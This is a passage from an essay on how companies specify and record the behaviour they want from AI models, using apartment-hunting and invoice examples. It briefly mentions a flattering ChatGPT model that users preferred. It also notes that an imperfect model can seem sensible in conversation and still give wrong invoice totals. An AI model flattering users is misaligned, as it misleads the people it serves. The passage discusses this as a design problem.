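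Talking to users won't always be enough. Many ChatGPT users liked the flattering model, so asking for their preferences might have led to more flattery. People's interests also conflict. An apartment hunter may only want a quick answer, while the manager wants the assistant to pass them to a salesperson. Someone has to decide whose wishes come first, because that can't be settled by testing.

The company should also keep a record of what it decides. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same product description and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and that writing tests forces them to agree. A list of answered questions, with entries such as "return the full total, even when the supplier offers a discount", would do this equally well. A perfect model would only have to read the list, but an imperfect one might read it and still return the discounted total on some invoices.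 Both could ask the bookkeeper sensible questions, so the company couldn't tell from the conversation which kind it had.
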